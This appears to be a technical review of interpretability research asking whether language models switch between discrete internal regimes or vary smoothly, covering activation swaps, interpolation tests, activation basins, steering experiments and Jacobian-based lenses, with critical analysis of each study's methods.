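On prompts where the solvers clearly disagree, switching would produce values near 0 and 1, while blending would produce many in between.

Even values near 0 and 1 would not settle what counts as a different algorithm. Huber regression treats small errors as ordinary regression does and limits the influence of errors above a threshold, so it is the same as ordinary regression when the threshold is high enough. Elastic net has a parameter that moves it continuously from ridge to lasso regression. A transformer could appear to switch algorithms when it had only adjusted a parameter like this one.

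### Changing the solver from inside

Zhang and Ma also tried to change the solver directly. In the middle layers of the 306-million-parameter model, they found directions that carried information about which solver suited the data. They replaced this part of an activation with the corresponding part from a prompt that suited a different solver. The model's answer then most closely matched the intended solver in 73.8% of cases, compared with 18.7% when the replacement came from a random prompt. The directions therefore influence the kind of answer the model gives. The experiment doesn't show whether they switch the model between distinct solvers or change its answer gradually, because a full replacement would produce a different answer either way.

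The swaps raised the model's error much less than expected. They should generally push the model towards the wrong solver for its data. Judging by the fixed solvers' errors, using the solver suited to the opposite regime raises the error by 0.13 on average, so a complete change in 74% of prompts should raise it by about 0.1. The measured increase was 0.012. Zhang and Ma take this small increase as a sign that the swap was selective, which would support their interpretation. Alternatively, many swaps may have moved an answer only just past the midpoint between two solvers. But the swaps succeeded more often, 85.9% of the time, in the quarter of prompts where the original answer was most clearly closest to one solver and therefore had further to move. These results are hard to reconcile without the individual answers.

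Zhang and Ma also trained Switch models, which are mixture-of-experts transformers with a hard router. The version comparable to the 167-million-parameter model had a slightly lower error, 0.174 against 0.182. In 71.6% of cases, the solver suited to a prompt was also the most common one among the prompts sent to the same expert. Random routing would score about 50%, because ridge suits half of all prompts. So a hard switch in the architecture need not correspond closely to a change of algorithm. They do not claim that their dense models contain a discrete router, and they limit their conclusions to this benchmark.

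### Algorithm A here, algorithm B there

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) give a formal way to state that a network uses different algorithms on different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, each from 1 to 10. The model might add the first two numbers and then the third, or add the last two and then the first.

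Researchers can test each possible algorithm by swapping parts of the model's activations between inputs. Suppose the model reads 2 + 3 + 4 and stores the partial sum 5. If researchers replace the part of the activation that holds this sum with the corresponding part from 5 + 1 + 7, where the partial sum is 6, the model should answer 6 + 4 = 10. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer measures how faithfully the algorithm describes the model's computation.

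At the middle layers, no single informative description was fully faithful. A combined model therefore divides the inputs into sets $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and so on, each with its own algorithm:

$$P_{xy} = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{on } \Delta_1 \\ \varnothing & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases} \qquad P_{yz} = \begin{cases} y + z & \text{on } \Delta_2 \\ \varnothing & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

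$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} P_{xy} + z & \text{on } \Delta_1 \\ x + P_{yz} & \text{on } \Delta_2 \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the partial sum plays no role there. This is the general formula with every weight set to 0 or 1. For example, Pîslar and colleagues describe a network that adds $x$ and $y$ first when $x$ is at most 3, and $y$ and $z$ first when $x$ is from 4 to 6. Swaps of $x + y$ should then work at $x = 3$ and fail at $x = 4$, while swaps of $y + z$ should do the reverse. If the network blended the two procedures, both kinds of swap would partially work on both sides of the boundary.

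Making a description more informative can make it less faithful. A description with no intermediate steps is always correct but explains nothing, so the researchers also measured the share of inputs covered by an informative description. On a second task, with 64 logic problems, single descriptions covered at most about half of the inputs if every swap had to work. One combination of two descriptions covered 75%, and another covered 88%.

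This improvement alone is weak evidence of switching. The method searches for sets of inputs on which each description works, so adding a description cannot reduce coverage, and the inputs in a set may have nothing else in common. Stronger evidence would be a simple rule, such as "$x$ is at most 3", that correctly predicted which description would work on new inputs. The search also scores activation swaps only between inputs in the same set, so it doesn't test swaps between inputs that supposedly use different algorithms.

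Some of the combined descriptions may not involve different algorithms. At layer 7, one combination treats $z$ as still separate for some inputs and $y + z$ as already computed for others. A network that followed the same steps at slightly different speeds for different inputs would produce this pattern. Pîslar and colleagues say that the network moves between stages gradually, and they use the combination to describe this more accurately, so the sharp boundaries in their description needn't exist in the network.

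### Several mechanisms on the same input

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) later used combined causal models without assigning each input to a single mechanism. It tested nine pretrained models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea." When asked what Tim loves, a model could look up the fourth group, find the group that contains Tim, or follow a direct pointer to "tea".

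These mechanisms normally agree, so a switch between them can't be detected from the answers alone. The researchers swapped in activations from prompts designed to make each mechanism point to a different answer. With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer near the start and end of the list, but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle.

For the small model Gemma-2-2B, they fitted a formula that adds the contributions of all three mechanisms to the score of each possible answer $i$:

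$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The groups favoured by position, name and pointer are $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, because position also favours neighbouring groups, and its width $\sigma$ depends on that group's place in the list. The other two terms each favour a single group, with a weight that also depends on the group's place. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only position and favoured a single group scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating all answers as equally likely.

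This is the most direct evidence here that pretrained models combine mechanisms, but it has the same weakness as the regression sweeps. Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the probabilities over 150 swaps for each combination of positions before fitting the formula. A model that followed position in 60% of those swaps and the name in 40% would have the same average as one that gave the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40% in every swap. The probabilities from individual swaps would show whether the model uses one mechanism in each swap or divides its probability between the two.

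## Do interventions show thresholds or smooth change?

A pattern in a model's activations may have no effect on what the model does, as Dai and colleagues found with belief states in OLMo-2-1B. Researchers can test for an effect with an intervention, in which they change one activation and keep the text the same. Any change in the output must then come from the intervention.

Most interventions replace an activation completely, like the swaps between clusters in toy transformers, or push it a fixed distance, like the transplant of regimes from reasoning models into base models. They can show that two internal states lead to different outputs, but both hypotheses predict that. A test of discreteness has to move an activation gradually from its value in one context, $h_A$, to its value in another, $h_B$:

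$$h(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,h_A + \alpha\,h_B$$

Researchers then plot the output as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. If the contexts belong to discrete regimes, the output should barely change at first, then jump, then level off. If the computation varies continuously, the output should change steadily.

### How a smooth change can look like a jump

Suppose researchers move an activation from its value in the bakery prose to its value in the sum, and compare the model's scores for two next tokens, "95" and "and". The table shows invented numbers for two models. The gap is the score for "95" minus the score for "and", and the probability is the softmax probability of "95" if these are the only two options.

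| $\alpha$ | Gap, gradual model | Probability of "95" | Gap, threshold model | Probability of "95" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0.005% | −10 | 0.005% |
| 0.2 | −6 | 0.2% | −9.8 | 0.006% |
| 0.4 | −2 | 12% | −9 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 88% | 9 | 99.99% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 99.8% | 9.8 | 99.994% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.995% | 10 | 99.995% |

The gradual model's scores change at a constant rate, but its probability stays below 1% for the first quarter of the path and above 99% for the last quarter. Both models would therefore seem to switch on a plot of probabilities. Researchers should instead plot the scores, which distinguish the two models, or the activations in a late layer.

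Real steering experiments show the same effect. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering as a steady shift in the log odds of a concept, which a softmax-like function turns into an S-shaped change in behaviour with a "phase boundary". The predictions correlated with measured behaviour at 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, although the steady relation broke down under very strong steering. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) likewise reports mostly S-shaped curves for how often another language model found concepts such as "joy" and "evil" in the steered text. A sharp boundary in behaviour is therefore compatible with a smooth internal change.

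The straight path itself adds a little steepness. Transformers rescale activations before processing them, so the direction of an activation matters more than its length. On a straight line between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the direction turns twice as fast in the middle as at the ends. Some later experiments avoid this by rotating the activation at constant length.

### Stable regions

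Early evidence of plateaus came from *Interim research report*, a 2024 LessWrong post on GPT-2. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, then studied Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activation at the last token of one prompt, just after the first layer, and moved it to the corresponding activation from another prompt, testing 50 evenly spaced points. At each point, they measured how far the final-layer activation had moved from its original value, and they found jumps in this distance. The final softmax can't explain the jumps, because they measured the activation before the unembedding.

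The output showed two plateaus with a sharp jump between them when one prompt ended "the street was very" and the other "the street was in". It changed almost steadily when the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". The researchers also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The typical curve was nearly straight in untrained models and became steeper with training and model size. This pattern depends on what the model has learned, unlike the sequence of settled tokens that Lioubashevski and colleagues studied.

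These regions are probably too narrow to be modes, because they seem to depend on the latest word. Janiak and colleagues measured the maximum slope for pairs of passages, on a scale where a steady change has a slope of 1 throughout. Pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently shared their last token, even when the passages had nothing else in common, while pairs with a maximum slope above 10 ended in different tokens. The design makes this result more likely, because the intervention changes only the last position and comes so early that the activation there still mostly represents the word itself. The jump in Qwen2-1.5B was smoother but still clear when they intervened after layer 7.

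Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between the two ends of a path, although the output usually crossed only one boundary. Each region therefore contains many of the small linear regions that individual neurons create, as a regime would have to. But the researchers compared the gates only at the two ends. Recording them at all 50 points would show whether most change sign together at the jump or one by one along the path.

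### A few large regions or many small ones?

Janiak and colleagues did not estimate the number of regions. A study from October 2026 provides some evidence. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, rotated activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B around a circle:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x \rVert\,(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta)$$

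where $x$ is a real activation, $\hat{x}$ is its direction and $u$ is a perpendicular direction. They passed each point on the circle through several layers and measured how fast the result moved as $\theta$ changed. Slow movement indicates a basin, where the layers draw nearby activations together. Fast movement indicates a barrier, where they push activations apart.

Circles through two randomly chosen natural activations usually had a barrier between them, but circles through two synthetic activations with similar statistics usually did not. The chance that a random natural pair had a higher barrier than a random synthetic pair, counting ties as half, ranged from 0.938 to 0.996.

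Those scores are hard to reconcile with a handful of global regimes. If a model had five equally common basins, two random activations would share one 20% of the time. Such pairs count as having no barrier, so the score could not exceed 0.90. By the same reasoning, each model's best score implies at least 25 basins in Llama, 36 in Qwen and 125 in OLMo, and possibly far more. These figures are rough because they rest on 128 pairs per model and because a curved basin could have a barrier between two of its own points.

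If plateaus exist to correct errors, many small basins make sense. A model that represents more features than its activations have dimensions can't keep them all perpendicular, so each active feature slightly disturbs the others. Layers that suppress small disturbances but let real features through would create a plateau around almost any natural activation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in six models in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They used directions for concepts such as gender and wealth, each computed as the difference between average activations on contrasting prompts.

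For each direction, they found the angle at which a rotation broke the plateau, meaning that the change in a late layer crossed a set threshold. They repeated this for mixtures of two directions and fitted

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the breaking angles for the pure directions, $\alpha$ is the angle for the mixture, and $\varphi$ sets its proportions. If $p = 2$, the pure directions have no special status. If $p$ is higher, a mixture has to go further than a pure direction to break the plateau. Concept directions gave a $p$ of about 2.3, while random directions and the main directions of variation gave about 2.

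The effect is real but small. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go only about 5% further than either one alone to reach the threshold. If each direction had its own independent threshold, the mixture would have to go 41% further. The result fits a model with many features, each partly protected from noise, better than one with a few global modes. It also means that a plateau followed by a jump is not enough to tell a regime from a single feature.

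### Refusal and language

Larger basins could still exist alongside these small ones, and refusal may be one. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found that many activations had two basins along the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Activations from refusals and from compliant answers fell on opposite sides. The researchers asked the model why the sky is blue and pushed only the first token of its answer into the refusal basin. The model refused, and its later activations also fell in that basin.

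The continued refusal looks like a mode that persists after the push ends, but the model may keep refusing only because of what it has already written. Forcing it to write its original answer after the push would show whether later activations still move to the refusal side. The basins also come from a few examples. These show how much the layers stretch the space, but they don't trace how the chance of refusal changes along the path.

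In Llama 3.1 8B, Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek. They plotted these basins on a surface built from the directions between the three languages, so we can't use the number of basins in this view to infer how many the model has, for languages or anything else. The English basin was the largest, which they interpret as a sign that English has a special role in the model.

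They then tried to make the model continue English text in Chinese. Their method adjusted the strength of the push for each activation so that the activation landed in the slowest part of the neighbouring basin. On general web text, the share of Chinese tokens rose to 77.9%, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. Choosing the ideal strength for every token, with the results known in advance, would have given 82.4%. On Wikipedia text, the gain was only one point, from 68.1% to 69.1%, while the ideal strengths would have given 79.1%.

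The basins therefore help predict how hard to push. That doesn't establish a threshold, because a fixed push also ignores how close each activation already is to Chinese. A fairer comparison would adjust the strength so that every activation reached the same position along the English–Chinese direction. If aiming for the basin still worked better, the basins would contain information that a continuous scale does not.

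### The border between thinking and answering

Some reasoning models mark the end of their thinking with a closing tag and then write an answer. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average activations of the two parts differ in most layers. If we project each activation onto the direction between those averages, the typical value changes sign abruptly at the closing tag. The direction stays largely the same after correcting for the different words in the two parts.

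The sudden flip is weak evidence of an internal switch, because the tag is a sudden change in the text and every later token can attend to it. An average over many answers shows that the change happens at the same place each time, but not whether the model has intermediate states or would enter them if the tag's influence were weaker.

Attempts to control the border suggest there is no simple global switch. Pushing activations along the direction in one layer closed at most about 40% of the gap in log probability between the two kinds of text when steering towards thinking, and about 10% when steering towards answering. Pushing in several layers seemed to work better. One attention head controlled almost the whole shift on short prompts but not on longer ones. The direction also differs between maths and other subjects, though it would probably be more consistent if a single thinking mode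 worked the same way everywhere. A stronger test would gradually move the activations at the tag towards those of an ordinary line break and record how the scores for typical thinking and answering words change.

### Commitment to an answer

A model can also seem to change abruptly when it settles on an answer. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (*Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, 2025) tested whether steering becomes harder at that point. They took a solution by Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, restarted the model many times from each token with alternative tokens, and recorded how often it reached each final answer. They also built a steering vector from 500 solutions that reached one answer and 500 that reached others.

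One problem asked for the profit or loss on a book. At the 114th token, the model wrote "loss", and the correct answer, a 3% profit, became very unlikely. Steering towards the correct answer had worked fairly well until then, but its success dropped to nearly zero. Across the solution, steering success and the unsteered probability of the correct answer had a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales. The steering experiments covered only four problems because the repeated restarts take a lot of compute.

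The drop could occur even if the model's response to steering stayed the same. Zur and colleagues define success as the increase in an answer's probability. If steering always added 2 to the log odds, it would raise a probability of 40% to 83%, but a probability of 0.1% only to 0.7%. Steering would therefore appear to stop working once nearly all the probability was on another answer. The probability also changed because of a visible, sampled word rather than a hidden transition. A better test would compare how much steering changes the log odds before and after the word "loss".

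Their second experiment suggests that commitment to an answer isn't entirely visible in the text. They trained linear maps to predict the distribution of final answers from Llama's activations, and from those of Gemma-2 2B reading the same text. On ten problems, Llama's activations gave a lower error, 0.11 against 0.19 at layer 8. Searches for reasoning phases have usually lacked this kind of control. However, the smaller Gemma model may represent the text less well. The maps also predicted probabilities, which can vary gradually.

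### Groups of possible continuations

A model may give several different answers to the same prompt, and some researchers have looked for a separate mechanism behind each. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) generated 500 different answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They grouped the answers by meaning and by which features of the question had raised the answers' scores. They report that steering a group's features affected how strongly the model preferred that group's answers.

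All 500 answers follow the same question, so the model's activations at the end of the question were the same for every answer. Those groups therefore describe which parts of that one state support each answer, not separate states of the model. The same state can support several answers at once, so steering can make one of them more likely without moving the model from one mode to another.

The number of groups also depends on a setting. The method minimises

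$$H + \beta\left[\gamma D_{\text{meaning}} + (1-\gamma) D_{\text{mechanism}}\right]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the grouping, the $D$ terms measure how much the answers within a group differ, and $\gamma$ balances the two. When $\beta$ is near zero, every answer falls in one group, and when it is very large, each answer gets its own. For a question about who sang a song, Cho and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ split broad groups into narrower ones that inherited some of their features. They present this as a useful choice of detail, but a set of discrete regimes should have a number that doesn't keep changing with the setting.

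### Supporting one option or eliminating the others

A person can answer a multiple-choice question by looking for the right option or by ruling out the wrong ones. *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether these two framings put a model into different internal states. The researchers added a new, untrained token to the end of each prompt, where they could read and replace activations. In the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the activations at this token formed visibly separate groups for the two framings. The researchers then swapped these activations between prompts with the same question.

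| Model and test | Support prompt: before → after swap | Elimination prompt: before → after swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, general knowledge (MMLU) | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% |
| Qwen, Chinese medical questions | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% |
| GLM-4-9B, Chinese medical questions | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% |

The swaps clearly affected the answers, but not in the way a transfer of modes would. On the medical questions, Qwen was less accurate with the elimination prompt (74.4%) than with the support prompt. If the swapped activation carried an elimination mode, it should have lowered the support prompt's accuracy towards 74.4%. Instead, accuracy rose to 80.3%. In all eight cases in the table, accuracy was higher with the swap than with either prompt without it.

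The swap seems more likely to have combined information from two readings of the same question. The scoring may also have helped, because each prompt came in two versions and a question counted as correct only if the model answered both correctly. Anything that made the answers more consistent could therefore raise the score. Gao and colleagues report that comparing the swap with combined answers from both prompts distinguishes it from simple voting. Swapping activations between two wordings of the same framing would show whether the difference in framing matters.

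The experiment can't show whether there is a threshold between the two states, because every swap replaced one activation entirely with the other. Researchers could easily test this with the existing prompts by mixing the two activations in varying proportions and seeing whether the answer scores change steadily or jump.

### Objections to these tests

A mixture of two natural activations may be unlike anything the model produces on real text. Finlayson and colleagues could often tell natural activations from synthetic ones by how much their length grew in the next layers. The synthetic activations gradually behaved more like natural ones as they passed through the model. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), activations built from sparse autoencoder features also lacked the plateaus of natural ones. So a jump in the middle of an interpolation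 may come from the model moving an unnatural mixture towards the nearest natural activation.

A jump that appears only with artificial mixtures of activations would still be a real property of the model, but it wouldn't show that the model jumps between states on natural text. Researchers can check whether the intermediate activations resemble natural ones, and they can also create intermediate states by changing the text instead of mixing activations. Zhang and Ma did something close to this when they gradually changed the examples in a prompt, and the average answers shifted smoothly from matching one solver to matching another. The best evidence for a threshold would be a jump both when activations are mixed and when the text is changed gradually.

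Pushing an activation far enough in any direction will change the output. The 2024 post on GPT-2 reported that a push towards another real activation had more effect than a random push of the same size. A co-author later added that a poor baseline might explain much of the difference. Lee and Heimersheim had developed a better baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, and with it the errors of sparse autoencoders no longer seemed to have an unusually large effect on predictions.

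Researchers can solve this problem by matching the control to the real intervention in more than size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built control directions from the differences between randomly paired real activations. These directions have the same general statistics as directions built from matched prompts, but no shared concept. In an interpolation test, researchers can similarly choose pairs of activations from the same supposed regime that are as far apart as the pairs from different regimes. If the jump is just as large within a regime, the border between regimes has no special role.

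A different objection applies to claims that a network implements a particular algorithm, including one that switches between modes. Researchers test such a claim by swapping parts of activations, as Pîslar and colleagues did, often using a map to translate between activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, it can match almost any network to any algorithm.

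If every input produces a different activation, a complex enough map can identify the input, apply the algorithm itself, and pick an activation that leads to the desired answer. Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something. With a map that complex, a researcher could also find a "reasoning mode" variable in an untrained network.

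Researchers can limit the map, for example to linear functions, and require a trained network to do better than an untrained one under the same limit. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so this comparison can detect something the network has learned. But they see no principled way to decide how complex the map should be, and a strict limit could miss a real mode because there is evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly.

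Interpolation tests don't need such a map, but they need a measure of distance, and a flexible enough measure can hide any jump. If we stretched the scale in the invented example so that most of the steps fell between 0.4 and 0.6, the threshold model would appear to change gradually. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the curve and base it on something independent of the output, such as how far apart natural activations usually are.

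## What would a separate lens for each regime show?

An interpolation test follows one path at a time between two activations. A lens built from Jacobians summarises how a model responds to small changes in every direction, so it can test whether supposed regimes differ in how they turn inputs into outputs. The usual lenses apply one map per layer to every context, which could hide differences between regimes. A regime-conditioned lens is instead a set of lenses, each fitted on the contexts in one supposed regime. These separate lenses should describe the model's responses better than a single lens if the model has regimes, but also if its responses vary smoothly across contexts.

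### One map for every context

The simplest lens is the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate activation as if the layers in between did nothing:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

This works well only if the layer stores information in the same coordinates as the final layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report that it works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it favoured some tokens over others regardless of the text, with a bias of four or five bits in most layers.

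Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in total.

The Jacobian lens uses the averaged Jacobian $J_\ell$ instead of a trained correction:

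$$\text{Jacobian lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

The tuned lens shows what the model will probably predict, given an activation. The Jacobian lens shows which tokens the activation tends to promote. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares them on a prompt where the model has to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at progressively later layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the model, and "Mars" appeared only lower in its rankings.

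Fitting a separate tuned lens for each regime is risky because a lens can improve its predictions without using the activation. For example, if the next token in arithmetic contexts is often a digit, a tuned lens fitted only on those contexts could improve by setting its bias vector $b_\ell$ to favour digits. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from $b_\ell$. Researchers who fit separate tuned lenses should therefore compare them with lenses that have separate vectors $b_\ell$ but share one matrix $A_\ell$. The Jacobian lens is the better choice for separate fitting because it has no $b_\ell$, while the logit lens has no fitted parameters and so would be the same in every regime.

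### What an average can hide

Suppose pushing an activation in a certain direction raises the score of the token "95" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the rest. The average effect is zero, so a Jacobian lens would show no connection between the direction and the token, even though the direction changes the score in every context.

Separate lenses would recover the effect if the groups matched the two kinds of context. Let $J_c$ be the Jacobian in context $c$, $\bar J$ the average over all contexts, and $\bar J_r$ the average within regime $r$, which contains a share $\pi_r$ of the contexts. The total spread of the Jacobians then splits into two parts:

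$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J_c - \bar J\rVert^2 = \underbrace{\sum_r \pi_r \lVert \bar J_r - \bar J\rVert^2}_{\text{between regimes}} + \underbrace{\sum_r \pi_r\, \mathbb{E}_{c \in r}\lVert J_c - \bar J_r\rVert^2}_{\text{within regimes}}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The two parts have a practical meaning. If researchers add a small random vector to an activation and use a lens to predict the change in the final layer, a single lens has an expected squared error proportional to the total spread. With separate lenses, only the spread within regimes remains.

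The table shows the split for a single slope, with two groups of equal size.

| How the slope varies | Single lens | Separate lenses | Spread between groups | Spread within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in one group, −1 in the other | 0 | 1 and −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or −1, unrelated to the groups | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rises evenly from −1 to 1, cut in the middle | 0 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

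In the last row, separate lenses remove three quarters of the error even though there are no regimes. K-means has the same effect when it cuts a continuum in half. Even if we divide $n$ contexts into $K$ groups at random, some of the spread will be between groups. Its expected share is $(K-1)/(n-1)$, which is 0.4% for five groups of 200 contexts each but 10% for five groups of eight.

The split also depends on how we measure the size of a Jacobian. In Gemma-4-31B, the final normalisation shrinks some directions about 30 times more than others, so directions that hardly affect the output can dominate the Jacobian's raw entries. Comparing Jacobians that include the final normalisation and the unembedding is safer.

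### Which directions survive the average

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) analyse what the averaging keeps. Their "shared modes" and "context-specific modes" are directions along which a small change grows or shrinks, not regions of states, so I'll call them directions here.

Their basic model divides each Jacobian into a shared part $S$, which has the same input and output directions in every context, and a remainder $R_c$ that varies:

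$$J_c = S + R_c$$

Averaging leaves $S$ unchanged, but the remainders largely cancel if the same push has unrelated effects in different contexts. If the remainders are typically no larger than $S$ and overlap by at most 1% on Ostrow and colleagues' measure, their average is at most 10% as large as $S$.

They also derive a formula that doesn't need exactly shared directions. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

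$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the model's response to a push along $v$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the response is from one later token to the next, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is between contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1. The lens therefore favours directions with large effects that are consistent across later tokens and contexts.

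We can use these definitions to work out what the average would do to real regimes. Suppose there are two equally common regimes, the response has size 1 wherever it occurs, and lag coherence is perfect.

| Effect of a push along $v$ | Average size $a$ | Context coherence $\rho_c$ | Strength in a single lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both regimes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite in the two regimes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
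| Perpendicular in the two regimes | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Occurs in only one regime | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A direction that has an effect in only one regime still has perfect context coherence, because contexts with no response reduce the average size of the effect without reducing its coherence. High context coherence is therefore not evidence against regimes. A single lens would also still show such a direction, but if the regime covered 2% of contexts, the direction would appear at only 2% of its full strength.

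Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained on data from an HMM with three hidden variables. In one experiment, a visible key in the previous token determined whether the current token showed a variable's true state or its opposite. For an ideal predictor, a key that reverses the state half the time reduces context coherence to zero. As in the "95" example, the variable still matters for prediction but disappears from the average.

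In the trained transformers, the lens ranked the three variables in the predicted order. But the variable that was reversed by its key half the time had much higher context coherence than in the ideal predictor. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to extract information that doesn't depend on context. For instance, a model could first undo the reversal and then process the true state the same way every time. A discrete switch in the data would then have little effect on the Jacobians of later layers.

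Ostrow and colleagues also computed 768 individual Jacobians in each of four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The texts came from 16 datasets that included Python code, news, recipes and Wikipedia articles in six languages. The average Jacobian looked very different from the individual ones, but this can happen without regimes. In their example, every matrix has the same set of strengths, assigned to directions in random order, so all the directions are equally strong in the average.

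These Jacobians would be good data for measuring the spread between and within kinds of text, although each dataset has only six prompts. Even if the 96 prompts were divided into 16 groups at random, about 16% of the spread in the prompts' average Jacobians would be between groups.

Compressing the activations with PCA before searching for regimes, as Gupta and Kumar seem to have done, could discard many of the directions that matter for the output. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction can be strong in the Jacobian lens while accounting for almost none of the variance in activations. In Claude models, the part of an activation that a few of the lens's token directions can express accounts for at most 10% of the variance.

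### Regions with their own geometry

Some researchers already divide activation space into regions and describe each one separately. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted a mixture of factor analysers to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. This model describes an activation $x$ in region $k$ as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are its ten main directions of variation, $z$ gives the position along them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Each activation also gets a probability of belonging to each region. The researchers fitted versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each on 100 million activations.

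Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme such as film genres. Gemma's regions mostly followed particular tokens, especially when there were many regions, while most of Llama's remained thematic even with 32,000. Related regions were often close together. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

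The regions are useful for controlling the model. In Gemma, moving activations towards a region's centre achieved roughly twice the median steering score of sparse autoencoder features. The score combined fluency with how well the text matched the intended concept. Using more regions didn't consistently improve the scores. Shafran and colleagues suggest that adding regions may mainly split broad concepts into narrower ones.

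They also tested which information each part of the description carried. In Gemma, the region centres alone were enough to control which continent, country or language the model associated with a place. But location within a region also matters, because accuracy fell from 80% to 39% when the researchers used only the centres on multiple-choice questions, where the relevant information was the position of the right answer.

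Like other clusters, these regions don't show that the model computes differently in different places, because the matrix $W_k$ describes how activations vary within a region and not how the model responds to that variation, which would take a Jacobian. The three chosen region counts are also far too high to correspond to a few global modes. But the method assigns activations to regions without using a lens, so if researchers merged the regions into a few larger ones, it could supply the groups for a regime-conditioned test.

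### How fitting choices can decide the result

An attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 failed. On 60 new prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own top token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers compared in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the five tokens after the top token, which is more surprising because it averages over effects on later positions. The lens was computed from only 30 sequences, but using 150 made little difference.

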